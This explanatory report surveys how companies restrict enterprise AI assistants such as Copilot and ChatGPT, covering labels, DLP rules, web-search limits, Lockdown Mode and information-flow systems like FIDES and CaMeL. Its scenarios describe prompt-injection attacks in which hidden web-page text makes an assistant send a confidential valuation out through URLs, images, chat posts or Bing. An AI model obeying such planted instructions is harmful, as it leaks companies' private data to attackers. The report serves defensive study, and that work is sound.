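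A DLP rule can go further and keep Copilot from processing any file with a given label, encrypted or not. But according to Microsoft, a blocked file can still appear among the citations under an answer, although Copilot has not used its content. In *Why Copilot Access to "Restricted" Passwords Isn't as Big an Issue* (2025), Microsoft 365 specialist Tony Redmond writes that labels alone don't protect a document's metadata, so confidential files can still turn up in Copilot searches.

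These rules have gaps that an administrator could easily miss. They don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP doesn't scan files that an employee uploads into a prompt. A change to a rule can also take four hours to apply. Microsoft closed one gap in 2026 by extending the rules from files in its cloud storage to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on an employee's own computer, according to *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

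Labels on sites and chats cause further confusion. Files do not inherit the label of the site that holds them, so a DLP rule that looks for confidential files won't catch a file just because it sits on an HR site labelled "Confidential". Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats. Channel Agent, a separate assistant for Teams channels, does not apply the DLP rules on labelled files. It also checks only the permissions of the person asking, so it may summarise a file for a whole channel even if some members can't open it.

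Even with these gaps, labels have an advantage over lists of sites. When an employee moves a file from a restricted site to an ordinary one, the file loses the site's protection but keeps its label. Atlassian gives this as a reason to use label exclusions in its assistant, Rovo. An administrator enters a label once, and Rovo blocks every file that has it, including files it has already indexed. Atlassian still recommends keeping site lists.

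### The same controls in ChatGPT

In October 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* complained that OpenAI seemed to offer none of Microsoft's compliance controls, and asked how ChatGPT would treat files with sensitivity labels. OpenAI has since addressed part of this complaint by letting administrators exclude files with selected labels, as well as limit ChatGPT to chosen SharePoint sites. OpenAI says both restrictions also apply when an employee pastes a direct link to a file.

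The administrator has to set up these exclusions in ChatGPT, even if the company already has DLP rules in Purview. For email, OpenAI requires a separate entry for each sublabel. The exclusions don't check the labels of attachments, so an ordinary message with a confidential spreadsheet attached could get past them. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests after every change.

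Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compares Copilot with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in tests from May 2026. The testers asked each assistant to summarise the same SharePoint file under different conditions. When a Purview rule blocked Copilot from reading a labelled file, the other three still read it. The rule applies only to Copilot, so this result is unsurprising, though Microsoft presents it as a security gap. The paper reports no test of OpenAI's own label exclusions.

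When testers hid a SharePoint site containing a file the user had not recently opened, none of the four assistants could find the file. When they restricted a site to groups that excluded the user, none could read the file, although Claude said it had found the file and gave a rough summary based on search metadata. A company with several assistants therefore gets more from correcting its SharePoint controls once than from writing rules for each product.

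Microsoft sells Copilot, and its test results are not entirely consistent. Claude failed to decrypt a file in one test but showed a decrypted preview in another. The only stated difference between the two tests was a rule for Copilot. The tests were also done before the July changes to search.

### Brenda and the restructuring plan

Suppose the restructuring plan is on an HR site that all staff can open, and Brenda, who has never seen the file, asks Copilot about her goals. The table shows what each control would do if it were the only one in place. For the encrypting label, suppose also that Brenda may view the file but not copy from it.

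| Control | Copilot | Organisation-wide search | Opening the file directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can use the plan | Can find it | Works |
| Hiding the site | Does not find it | Does not find it | Works |
| Leaving the site off the list of 100 | Does not find it | Does not find it | Works |
| DLP rule on the file's label | Does not use the text but may cite the file | Can find it | Works |
| Encrypting label without the right to copy | Gives a link but no summary | Can find it | Works |
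| Restricting the site to HR | Has no access | Does not find it | Blocked |
| Site or label exclusion in ChatGPT | No effect; only ChatGPT is blocked | Can find it | Works |

The DLP rule works surprisingly badly here. Copilot would leave February out of its answer, but it might cite a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". Brenda can learn a lot from the title alone, and since her permissions haven't changed, she can open the file and read the rest.

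Hiding the site deals with both Copilot and organisation-wide search, but Brenda can still open the plan if a colleague sends her the link or if she searches within the HR site. Restricting the site to HR would stop her, but if staff also use it to look up the holiday policy, they would lose access to that too. HR would do better to move the plan to a separate restricted site, or correct the permissions on that file, and keep the HR site hidden until that is done.

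### Objections to cleaning up first

EPC Group estimates that correcting access and labels takes four to six weeks for a limited group of users, eight to 16 weeks for a whole company, and six months where many individual files are open to everyone. As a consultancy, it has an interest in such estimates, but the range is plausible for work that depends on replies from hundreds of site owners. Many companies deploy the assistant before finishing this work. Schafer cites a survey in which only 43% of respondents said their organisations had thoroughly reviewed access before deployment.

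Licences can add to the cost. The list of 100 sites came with ordinary SharePoint plans, whereas hiding a site requires SharePoint Advanced Management, as Berry (2026) notes in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*. Copilot customers pay nothing extra for this, because Microsoft includes those tools with Copilot licences and lets a company hide any site once one employee has one. Labels can cost more, since Microsoft's *From Chaos to AI Ready in 30 Days* lists them as requiring the more expensive E5 licence or its government equivalent.

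The main reply to the cost objection is that a company needn't fix everything before it starts. It can hide the few sites that would do the most damage if exposed, begin with a small group of users, and repair the rest in order of risk. Schafer argues that executives need to know which weaknesses matter and have little use for a list of every faulty permission. This phased approach is sensible, but it weakens the case for correcting files first, because employees then use the assistant while many permissions are still wrong.

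Critics also doubt that labels are reliable. Employees may choose the wrong label or none, and a DLP rule that looks for labels will miss an unlabelled file however sensitive it is. In Microsoft's tests, Copilot could read an unlabelled file containing sensitive information of a kind Purview can detect. A correct label doesn't guarantee protection either. John reports that a coding error in early 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails that a DLP rule should have blocked.

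Microsoft uses default and automatic labels to rely less on employees' choices. *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* describes how it can also protect unlabelled files by extending SharePoint's permissions to downloaded copies. If HR removes someone from the site, that person should then lose access to the downloaded plan as well. This would help with the stray copies that undermine permission inheritance, but if the site's permissions are wrong, the downloaded copies will have the same wrong permissions.

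Access also widens again after the clean-up, because any employee who can share a file can open it to everyone. Reports help only if somebody runs them often enough. Microsoft's report on new sharing with "Everyone except external users" covers the previous 28 days, so a company that ran it once a quarter would miss about two-thirds of the quarter. EPC Group recommends monthly activity reports and quarterly snapshots of all permissions. A monthly report still misses two or three days in most months, but the snapshot should catch any access granted on those days that is still in place. Restricting important sites to named groups from the day they open is more dependable, because if an employee later shares a file too widely, people outside those groups still can't open it.

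The last objection is that caution makes the assistant less useful. When Microsoft announced the list of 100 sites, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024) called the restriction severe and noted that even its own small organisation had over 400 sites. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers. The July 2026 change made this worse for people who work on a hidden site every day, because Copilot no longer finds even the files they edited that morning. Microsoft replies that hiding is for a short list of high-risk sites while their owners correct the permissions. But an administrator under pressure may well leave a site hidden without getting the permissions corrected. The people who need its files will then get worse answers, while everyone else can still open them.

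## The case for restricting the web side

Ana, the analyst on the deal team, is allowed to read the Fabrikam valuation, so correcting permissions will not remove her access. When she asks about Fabrikam, the assistant reads the valuation, may read a web page that a stranger wrote, and can send text to servers outside the company. People who want to restrict the web side see this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out as the main danger. An outsider needs all three to steal the valuation through the assistant, so the company can stop the theft by removing any one of them from the session.

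They want a fixed rule to do this because they do not trust the model's judgement. Developers train models to ignore hostile instructions, but a model that ignores 99 of them may follow the hundredth, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. If the assistant has no tool for opening live web pages, no wording can make it open one. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls this kind of restriction deterministic and says OpenAI turns some features off entirely where it cannot offer "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety".

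Web search is an obvious thing to restrict because it both brings in untrusted content and sends text out. Restricting web search alone doesn't eliminate either risk, because emails from outsiders also bring in untrusted content and an app that can post messages can also send text out.

### The available settings

The table lists the main restrictions in Copilot and ChatGPT, from strictest to loosest.

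| Restriction | Who sets it | What it covers | If nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web search (Copilot) | Administrator, or users for themselves | Chosen users or groups | Web search is on, except in Microsoft's US government cloud |
| No web search (ChatGPT) | Workspace owner or administrator | The workspace or a role | OpenAI's help page on search gives no default |
| Web search only in a mode without company data (Copilot) | Administrator | Chosen users or groups | Web search also works alongside company data |
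| Cached pages only (ChatGPT) | Administrator or OpenAI | A role or the workspace | Search is live, except in some regulated workspaces |
| No web search when a prompt contains sensitive data (Copilot) | Compliance administrator | Each prompt from users under the rule | No prompt loses web search |
| Blocked sites (Copilot) | Administrator | The organisation | All sites are allowed |
| Web search only if company sources fail (ChatGPT) | User, within workspace settings | One conversation | ChatGPT decides when to search |

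Microsoft's main control is a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot". If an administrator doesn't configure it, web search is on unless the company has disabled a broader setting for optional online features. Disabling that setting also restricts other parts of Microsoft 365. Employees have their own switch for web search, but they can't use it to turn web search back on if an administrator has turned it off. In July 2026 Microsoft moved the employee's switch to Copilot's settings, where one choice covers both work and web use.

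In ChatGPT, removing web search from a role may also remove features that depend on it, such as deep research, which carries out long investigations and writes a report. The workspace switch does not cover third-party GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT built by outsiders. A separate setting controls access to those, so an administrator who wants no web search at all has to check both.

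The second-strictest restriction is an option in Microsoft's policy that turns web search off in Copilot's Work mode and leaves it on in Web mode and in Copilot Chat, the version without access to company content. Employees can still search both company files and the web, but not together. Microsoft has replaced the Work and Web tabs with the Work IQ button but still describes this option in terms of the two modes, so an administrator should test what happens with the button on and off. The separation also depends on employees, because Ana could still paste the valuation into a web session.

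### Blocking the search when the prompt is sensitive

Microsoft also lets a company keep web search for ordinary questions and block it for sensitive ones. A compliance administrator writes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that detects certain kinds of information in the prompt, such as credit card or passport numbers. When a prompt matches, Copilot skips the web search and answers from company sources. Microsoft says the rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot.

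A stricter version of the rule makes Copilot refuse the whole prompt. Bertram (2026) notes in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that the two versions use the same condition and differ only in the action, so an administrator who copies an existing rule can easily enforce the wrong one. He recommends testing the rule on a small group with one prompt that should match and one that should not.

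Microsoft scheduled the web-search rule for release between March and June 2026, and customers have to create or update a policy to get it. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches. A company could therefore see a DLP policy for Copilot listed and wrongly assume that it blocks something.

The rule suits information with a recognisable format, such as a card number. It would probably miss Ana's question about acquiring Fabrikam, because nothing in it looks like an identifier. The company could define its own type of sensitive information that includes the names of acquisition targets, but then the deal team would have to disclose every deal to whoever maintains the rule.

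Microsoft also says that the rule checks only the text an employee types. In one example, an employee asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document and find out whether Fabrikam has publicly announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies the document's main theme and searches Bing for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". If the employee's company considered its interest in clean energy confidential, a check on the prompt might not block this search, because Copilot can take the theme from the document.

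### Lists of sites

Microsoft released Copilot's blocklist of up to 1,000 domains in July 2026 and withdrew it within days of promoting it, according to Petri's *Microsoft Rolls Back Domain Exclusion for Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft gave no detailed reason. On 1 September it changed the feature's status on its product roadmap to "rolling out", with general availability due that month. Administrators should confirm that the list works in their own organisation before relying on it.

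Some administrators told Microsoft they would rather have an allowlist, which limits Copilot to sites the company trusts. This is much better for security, since an attacker can register a new domain faster than anyone can block it. OpenAI offers an allowlist in Codex, its coding assistant, and lets the user limit the kinds of request Codex sends. But somebody has to predict which sites employees will need. That may be manageable for programmers who look up documentation, but it is harder for a deal team that researches a different company every month.

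Either kind of list controls which sites the assistant uses, but data can still leak through a permitted site. In June 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers extract data from Copilot through Bing, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. Few companies would have thought to block Bing, which Copilot's web search depends on. A blocklist for Copilot's sources also does not filter the search query itself.

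The loosest arrangement, in which ChatGPT tries company sources before the web, barely restricts web search. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may" do this, and the model has to judge whether the company sources have answered the question. This ordering may reduce the number of web queries, but a company can't rely on it to stop any particular one.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI intends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it.

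According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

- ChatGPT reads only cached web pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds.
- It does not retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, is off.
- Users cannot let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
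- ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis, though it can still analyse files that a user uploads.

Images are restricted because displaying them can leak private data. To show a picture from the web, an application has to request it from an address, and a hostile instruction could make the assistant put private text into that address. Displaying the picture would then send the text to whoever runs the server.

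Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads, the sharing of conversations, or whether OpenAI may use conversations for training. It also does not change Codex's network access, so a company that puts its programmers in Lockdown Mode has to restrict Codex separately.

In a managed workspace, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. Unlike ChatGPT's ordinary additive roles, this one keeps its limits in force even if another role grants a capability it restricts, so the protection is much harder to undo by accident. To lift the limits, a workspace owner has to remove the person or group from the role. On a personal or self-serve Business account, users turn the mode on themselves and can turn it off for a single chat.

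### Connected apps in Lockdown Mode

For personal and self-serve accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes to anything in them when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, because some organisations depend on apps for critical work. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. A large company with careless app settings could therefore have weaker protection in Lockdown Mode than an individual with a personal account.

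OpenAI advises administrators to consider how an attacker might use each action. It rates any action in an untrusted app as high risk. Write actions in a trusted app, such as posting a message or editing a file, are also high risk unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Write actions with a limited audience are medium risk, as are read actions in trusted apps. A read action is a poor way to send data out, but it can supply private data for an attacker to send out by another route.

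OpenAI also rates administrator-managed company indexes as medium risk, and notes that searching an existing index can require fewer outbound requests than querying the source each time. In October it decided to retire synced connectors, which gives customers less opportunity to search an index instead. With a live app, each search sends a request to another company's service.

Suppose Ana's administrator puts the deal team in Lockdown Mode and allows only read actions in SharePoint. Ana asks ChatGPT about Fabrikam, and a cached web page contains a hidden instruction to add the valuation to a web address and open it. ChatGPT may try to follow the instruction, but its browsing tool can't open the live address, so the valuation doesn't leave the company this way. If the administrator had also allowed ChatGPT to post in a chat channel that includes outside advisers, a hidden instruction could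 get ChatGPT to post the valuation there.

OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not keep prompt injections out of the material that ChatGPT reads, and that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still change its behaviour or make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that data cannot escape, and it names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. For Ana, a web page that makes ChatGPT understate Fabrikam's debts could do as much harm as a leak, and stopping data from leaving would not prevent it.

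### Searching a stored copy of the web

A company can have cached browsing without the rest of Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT to pages in OpenAI's index and cache. An administrator can turn it on through a Lockdown Mode role, or OpenAI can configure it for the whole workspace. If it is turned on through the role, the other Lockdown Mode limits may apply too. Some regulated workspaces have the setting on by default. Employees may not see a label showing that it is on, and may notice only that some results are old or that ChatGPT can't open a link.

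Offline search helps with two of the problems in the Fabrikam question. The owner of a hostile site doesn't receive a request from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's query doesn't have to go to an outside search engine. OpenAI's wording varies on the second point. OpenAI says in its announcement of Lockdown Mode that no live requests leave its controlled network when ChatGPT browses, but its help page on offline search says only that the setting is designed to "reduce the chance" of queries reaching an outside provider, depending on the workspace's configuration. A company that needs the stronger assurance should ask OpenAI to confirm it for its own workspace.

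The drawback is that a stored copy of the web is incomplete and out of date to an unknown degree. OpenAI does not promise to refresh a page by any particular time. Pages may be missing because a site blocks automated visitors, requires a login, or builds its content with scripts, and new or rarely visited pages are less likely to be included. Results may not show when OpenAI saved the page. OpenAI advises against using offline search to find the latest information or to prove what a page said on a certain date.

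Missing recent information is a serious problem for some of the people who most need protection. A deal team wants yesterday's regulatory filing and this morning's share price, and it may have to show later what it relied on. Ana can upload the filing herself, but only if she knows it exists. A lawyer researching a statute that has not changed in five years, however, may lose almost nothing by searching offline.

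### Keeping outsiders' emails away from the assistant

A company can also leave the web connected and remove some of the untrusted content. In August 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using emails from outside senders (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The rule is off by default, and a compliance administrator chooses which employees it covers. Microsoft has scheduled general release for February 2027.

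The rule checks the sender's domain against the organisation's own list and does not inspect the message. That makes it predictable, but it treats a long-standing client the same as a stranger. A salesperson whose customers all write by email would lose much of Copilot's value. Hostile text could still get in if a colleague forwarded an outsider's message or saved a supplier's document in SharePoint, since both would then count as internal.

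The rule probably makes most sense for people who receive many unsolicited emails and handle sensitive files, such as recruiters and senior executives. It doesn't filter web pages, so it can complement a restriction on web search but not replace one.

### What a company loses without the web

Microsoft argues for leaving the web connected. Its *Optimize Microsoft Copilot configuration settings* (2026) puts web search first among ten recommended settings, saying that current public information makes answers more accurate and reduces reliance on old training data. It adds that customers who configure Copilot correctly show "measurable improvements" in usage and satisfaction. Microsoft gives no figures for this claim, which covers all ten settings together, so it is weak evidence for the value of web search alone.

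*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from ServiceNow Research and several Canadian research institutions, tests assistants on 100 research tasks that need both company files and the web. The tasks are set in fictional companies. In one, an employee of a grocery chain called Lee's Market asks how it can use FSMA 204, a US food-traceability rule, to improve food safety and customer trust. Some of the facts a good report needs are on a public web page, and others are mixed with irrelevant material in the company's spreadsheets, slides, emails and chats.

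The main score, insight recall, is the share of these facts that appear in the agent's report. A language model marks the report and considers at most five more statements than there are correct facts, so an agent can't score well by copying out whole files. In a check of 264 statements, human evaluators agreed with the model's marks about 91% of the time.

The researchers' own agent found about 37% of the facts with GPT-5 and 13% to 16% with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's Deep Research did best, with 42%, but in an easier version where the researchers gave it the files directly. No agent retrieved the knowledge it needed from the open web. In the Lee's Market task, the agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" and never for "FSMA 204", although the term was in the question.

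This result is a poor basis for a policy of disconnecting the web, even though the agents would have lost none of the required public facts without it. They failed because they wrote vague queries, and stronger models have come out since 2025. An employee who typed "FSMA 204" into a search engine would have done better. The result is more useful as a warning about trying company sources first, which works only if the assistant detects what the company's files lack. *DRBench* reports that agents on every model it tested failed to do so.

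In *Don't Stop Early*, Salesforce researchers Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary office work. They had several systems write briefings for salespeople about ten real or prospective customers. They ran every system with web search alone, and ran some again with Salesforce's internal documents, customer records and chats as well. They scored the briefings on 124 questions a salesperson might need answered, from 1 for no useful answer to 5 for a complete one.

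With web search alone, the best system averaged 3.99, and about 72% of its answers scored 4 or higher. Adding internal search raised the average to 4.31 and the share of answers scoring 4 or higher to 82%, which is roughly 13 more such answers in each briefing on a checklist of 124 questions. For the other systems tested with and without internal search, that share rose by about eight percentage points.

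These results show that company data adds something to the web, but not what the web adds to company data, because the researchers did not test company data alone. Many questions may have answers in both places, so we can't conclude that the web is worth 72 points and the files ten. The task also favours the web, since a briefing about another company relies on what that company publishes. Ten accounts is a small sample. The researchers also did not enforce employees' permissions, so a real salesperson might get less from the internal search.

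A company could fill this gap cheaply for its own work. Microsoft's policy applies to groups, so an administrator could turn off web search for half of a department for a month, give both halves some of the same questions, and have someone mark the answers without knowing which half they came from. The results would be better evidence for deciding who needs the web than either study offers.

### Running the two searches apart

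A company might not have to give up either source if it could keep the two searches separate. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, noticed that the web and company parts of *DRBench* tasks "can be solved entirely in parallel". An agent can look up FSMA 204 without knowing anything about Lee's Market, and can search Lee's Market's files without the web. If most work is like this, an assistant could proceed as follows:

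1. A web session receives the public part of the question, searches, and writes notes. It never sees a company file.
2. A second session searches the company's files and has no connection to the web.
3. A third session receives both sets of notes and writes the answer. It can't search, open links, load images or use apps.

The session that writes the web queries has never read the files, so the queries can't contain anything from them. Hostile text from a web page could get into the notes and reach the third session, which has the private data, but that session can't send anything out. As with Lockdown Mode, the text could still distort the answer.

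Separating public from internal research need not make the work worse. Choubey and colleagues built a system that uses different agents for the two and gives each step only the earlier results it needs. When they instead ran the steps one after another and let every step see all earlier results, the share of strong answers fell from 82% to 76%, and the time rose from 47 minutes to 222. They changed the order and the sharing together, so either change might explain the fall in quality. Their system can also pass internal results to a public search if the plan calls for them, so it isn't a security barrier.

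The bigger doubt is whether real questions divide so neatly into company and web searches. The tasks in *DRBench* do, partly because the researchers started with a public web page, wrote a question from it, and then invented company facts to fit. The question therefore already contains what the agent has to look up. Gurung and colleagues wanted the opposite, so they built 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer supplies something the next question needs. Most of the chains mix company and web sources. In one, the agent has to find Lee's Market's private figure for traffic growth, 15%, and then the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%, which few employees will ever need to know. Neither benchmark can show how often one search depends on the other in an ordinary office.

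Some everyday questions do depend on company data. To check whether any current supplier has gone bankrupt, for example, the assistant needs the list of suppliers. Ana could read the internal answer and type the supplier's name into a web session herself. This is slower, but it lets a person decide what leaves the company. The delay is trivial for one or two names, but for 400 suppliers she would want the assistant to do it.

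Separation also doesn't hide anything in the question itself. If Ana tells the web session that the company is considering buying Fabrikam, the secret is in the session that can search the web. She would have to ask for Fabrikam's finances without mentioning the bid, and even that query contains the target's name. Follow-up questions are also a problem, because once the third session has combined the notes, the conversation contains private data. A request to "look that up online" then has to go to a fresh web session that can't see the earlier answer. Many employees would find this irritating, because they expect an assistant to remember what they were just discussing.

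## The case for tracking where each piece of data may go

Supporters of information-flow control would keep company and web searches in one conversation and put the restriction on the data instead.

Proponents argue that checking access when someone opens a file is not enough, because its contents can still be exposed afterwards. Once the assistant has retrieved the Fabrikam valuation from SharePoint, it can put the figure into a summary, a group chat, an email to an adviser or a web query, where the file's permissions no longer protect it. They conclude that anything the assistant makes from the valuation should be as restricted as the valuation itself.

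Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked on ways to track where data may go. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data an AI assistant reads, passes the labels on to whatever the assistant derives from that data, and checks them before every action. Ordinary software does the checking, so it still blocks a forbidden action if a web page tricks the model into attempting one.

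### Readers and trust

Each source's label records who may read it and how far the system trusts it. If an answer draws on several sources, its permitted readers are the people who may read all of them:

R(answer) = R(s1) ∩ R(s2) ∩ ...

R(s1) is the set of people who may read the first source, and ∩ means the members that two sets have in common.

Suppose file A, a sales forecast, is open to Dana, Eli and Fay, and file B, a salary review, is open only to Dana and Fay. The permitted readers of an answer from both are

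{Dana, Eli, Fay} ∩ {Dana, Fay} = {Dana, Fay}.

The assistant may give Dana the answer privately but may not post it in a chat that includes Eli. Checking only Dana's access would not block the post, since she may open both files. The restriction holds even if the answer mentions only the forecast, because the model had the salary review in its context when it wrote the answer, and nobody can reliably trace which passages influenced which words.

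An answer is only as trusted as its least trusted source. If Dana asks the assistant to add something from a stranger's web page to an answer based on two files written by colleagues, the whole answer becomes untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic rules for using these labels. The confidentiality rule lets the assistant send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that information. The rule for consequential actions, such as paying a bill, requires both the decision to act and the details of the action to come from trusted data.

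The confidentiality rule also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written to him. Once the assistant has read both emails, only Alex is permitted to read its reply, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own. It could do so if Priya had copied Marco on her email.

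### The readers of a web query

The search provider reads every web query, so it must be allowed to read everything the assistant had in its context when it wrote the query. That context can include public material, which anyone may read, but not file B, which only Dana and Fay may read. If the assistant opens a web page, the site's owner becomes a reader too.

This makes the order of work important. When Ana asks about Fabrikam, the assistant can search for "Fabrikam financials" and then open the valuation. If it opens the valuation first, the system applies the valuation's label to those same two words and blocks the search. A well-designed assistant would therefore finish its public searches before opening a restricted file. That won't help when it needs to search for which suppliers have gone bankrupt, because the suppliers' names come from a company file. Somebody would have to approve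 those searches or decide that the search provider may see the supplier list.

The rule can fail to protect what the employee types. Costa and colleagues normally label the user's message as trusted and public, so the assistant could send Bing Ana's remark that her company is considering buying Fabrikam. The company could give prompts a stricter label, but if every prompt were private to its author, the assistant couldn't search the web without approval.

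Some designs also relax the confidentiality rule, which suits email better than web search. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the decision to send came only from trusted material. Ana can then deliberately email the valuation to an outside lawyer. An attacker can't exploit this, because the attacker's text would make the context untrusted. But an assistant that had read only trusted files could also put the valuation into a web query to get better results. A company worried about what its queries reveal has to let data out only when the recipients are allowed to read it, and accept more blocked searches.

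### Checking everyone in the conversation

A system can also apply the intersection before the assistant reads anything. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this participant-aware access control. Under their rule, the assistant may use content only if everyone involved in the interaction has permission to see it. When Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant may retrieve only what both of them can open. If Bob copied in Charlie, Charlie's permissions count too. In a shared document, the permissions of everyone who can read the document count.

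If a useful file fails the test, the assistant can ask Alice for explicit consent to use it. An assistant that sends mail without her review has to leave the file out. Bhatt and colleagues don't think her review of the draft is enough, because a hidden instruction in Bob's email could make the assistant disguise a confidential fact as an innocent remark.

In Dana's chat with Eli, the assistant would never retrieve the salary review, so the system would have nothing to track afterwards. The drawback is that each added participant can only reduce what the assistant may use. If the deal team adds an outside adviser to its chat, the assistant might be able to use only public web pages and the few files the company has shared with that adviser.

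Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own documents. The documents' permissions don't carry over to the model, which may reveal what it learned, sometimes in paraphrase, to anyone who uses it. Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every sensitive document used to train it. Dana, Eli and Fay could use a model trained on file A, but Eli couldn't use one trained on both files.

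The company then has to trade users against documents. A model for the whole workforce can learn only from files open to the whole workforce, which may leave out most of what would make it useful. To find a good compromise, Bhatt and colleagues draw a graph that links each document to the people and groups who may open it, and look for a large block in which everyone is linked to every document. Finding the largest block is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They use a shortcut:

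1. Take the people and groups on an existing access control list.
2. Collect every document that all of them may open.
3. Add anyone else who may open all of those documents.
4. Repeat for each different list and keep the block with the most links.

Microsoft uses an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. Often there will be no fine-tuned model that everyone in a conversation is allowed to use, for example when one participant works for another company. The assistant must then use a general model instead.

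### Microsoft's FIDES

Under simple label tracking, an assistant that has read one untrusted email can take no further consequential action, because its whole context is now untrusted. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to avoid this. FIDES puts untrusted material in a variable, a named container, and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can then pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

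Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into a container and has a second, "quarantined" model summarise them. That model has no tools, so a hostile email can at worst make it write a bad summary. The planner then sends the summary without seeing it, so the decision to send it depends only on Dana's request.

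Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's reply to yes or no. An attacker might flip the answer but can't fit an instruction into it. The planner can also open the container, and the label on its contents then applies to everything that follows.

If the labels and rules are correct, FIDES guarantees that private data does not flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It does not stop people from drawing conclusions from the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the rules let the planner learn from a private file whether a bid is going ahead, and the planner searches for merger law only if it is. The query contains no private text, but the search provider could still guess that there is a bid. FIDES also assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy, and it doesn't prevent the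 model's own mistakes.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack systems. In the security tests, the data contains hostile instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple assistant without label checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three as successful against FIDES, but the researchers examined these and ruled them out.

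The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks. The containers are meant to keep the assistant useful, and they only partly succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks each assistant completed without an attack.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple, with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

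The checks cut the simple assistant's average score across the four settings from 84% to 42%, while FIDES averaged 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the simple assistant with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Some of the failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rule for consequential actions forbids.

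The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted, and its assistant would probably complete fewer tasks.

### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

CaMeL fixes the plan before the assistant reads any data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. For the Fabrikam question, they would work roughly like this:

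1. A planning model reads only Ana's request and writes a short program. The program searches the web for Fabrikam's finances, fetches the valuation, has a second model compare them, and shows Ana the result.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each result with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the stored results and writes the comparison.
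4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the records and allows or refuses it.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

A hostile web page can't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the page, but it can still corrupt a value that the program uses. If the program emails a report to an address it finds in a document, a hostile document could supply the attacker's address. To prevent this, the system records who may read the report, and a policy can block the email if the recipient isn't one of those readers.

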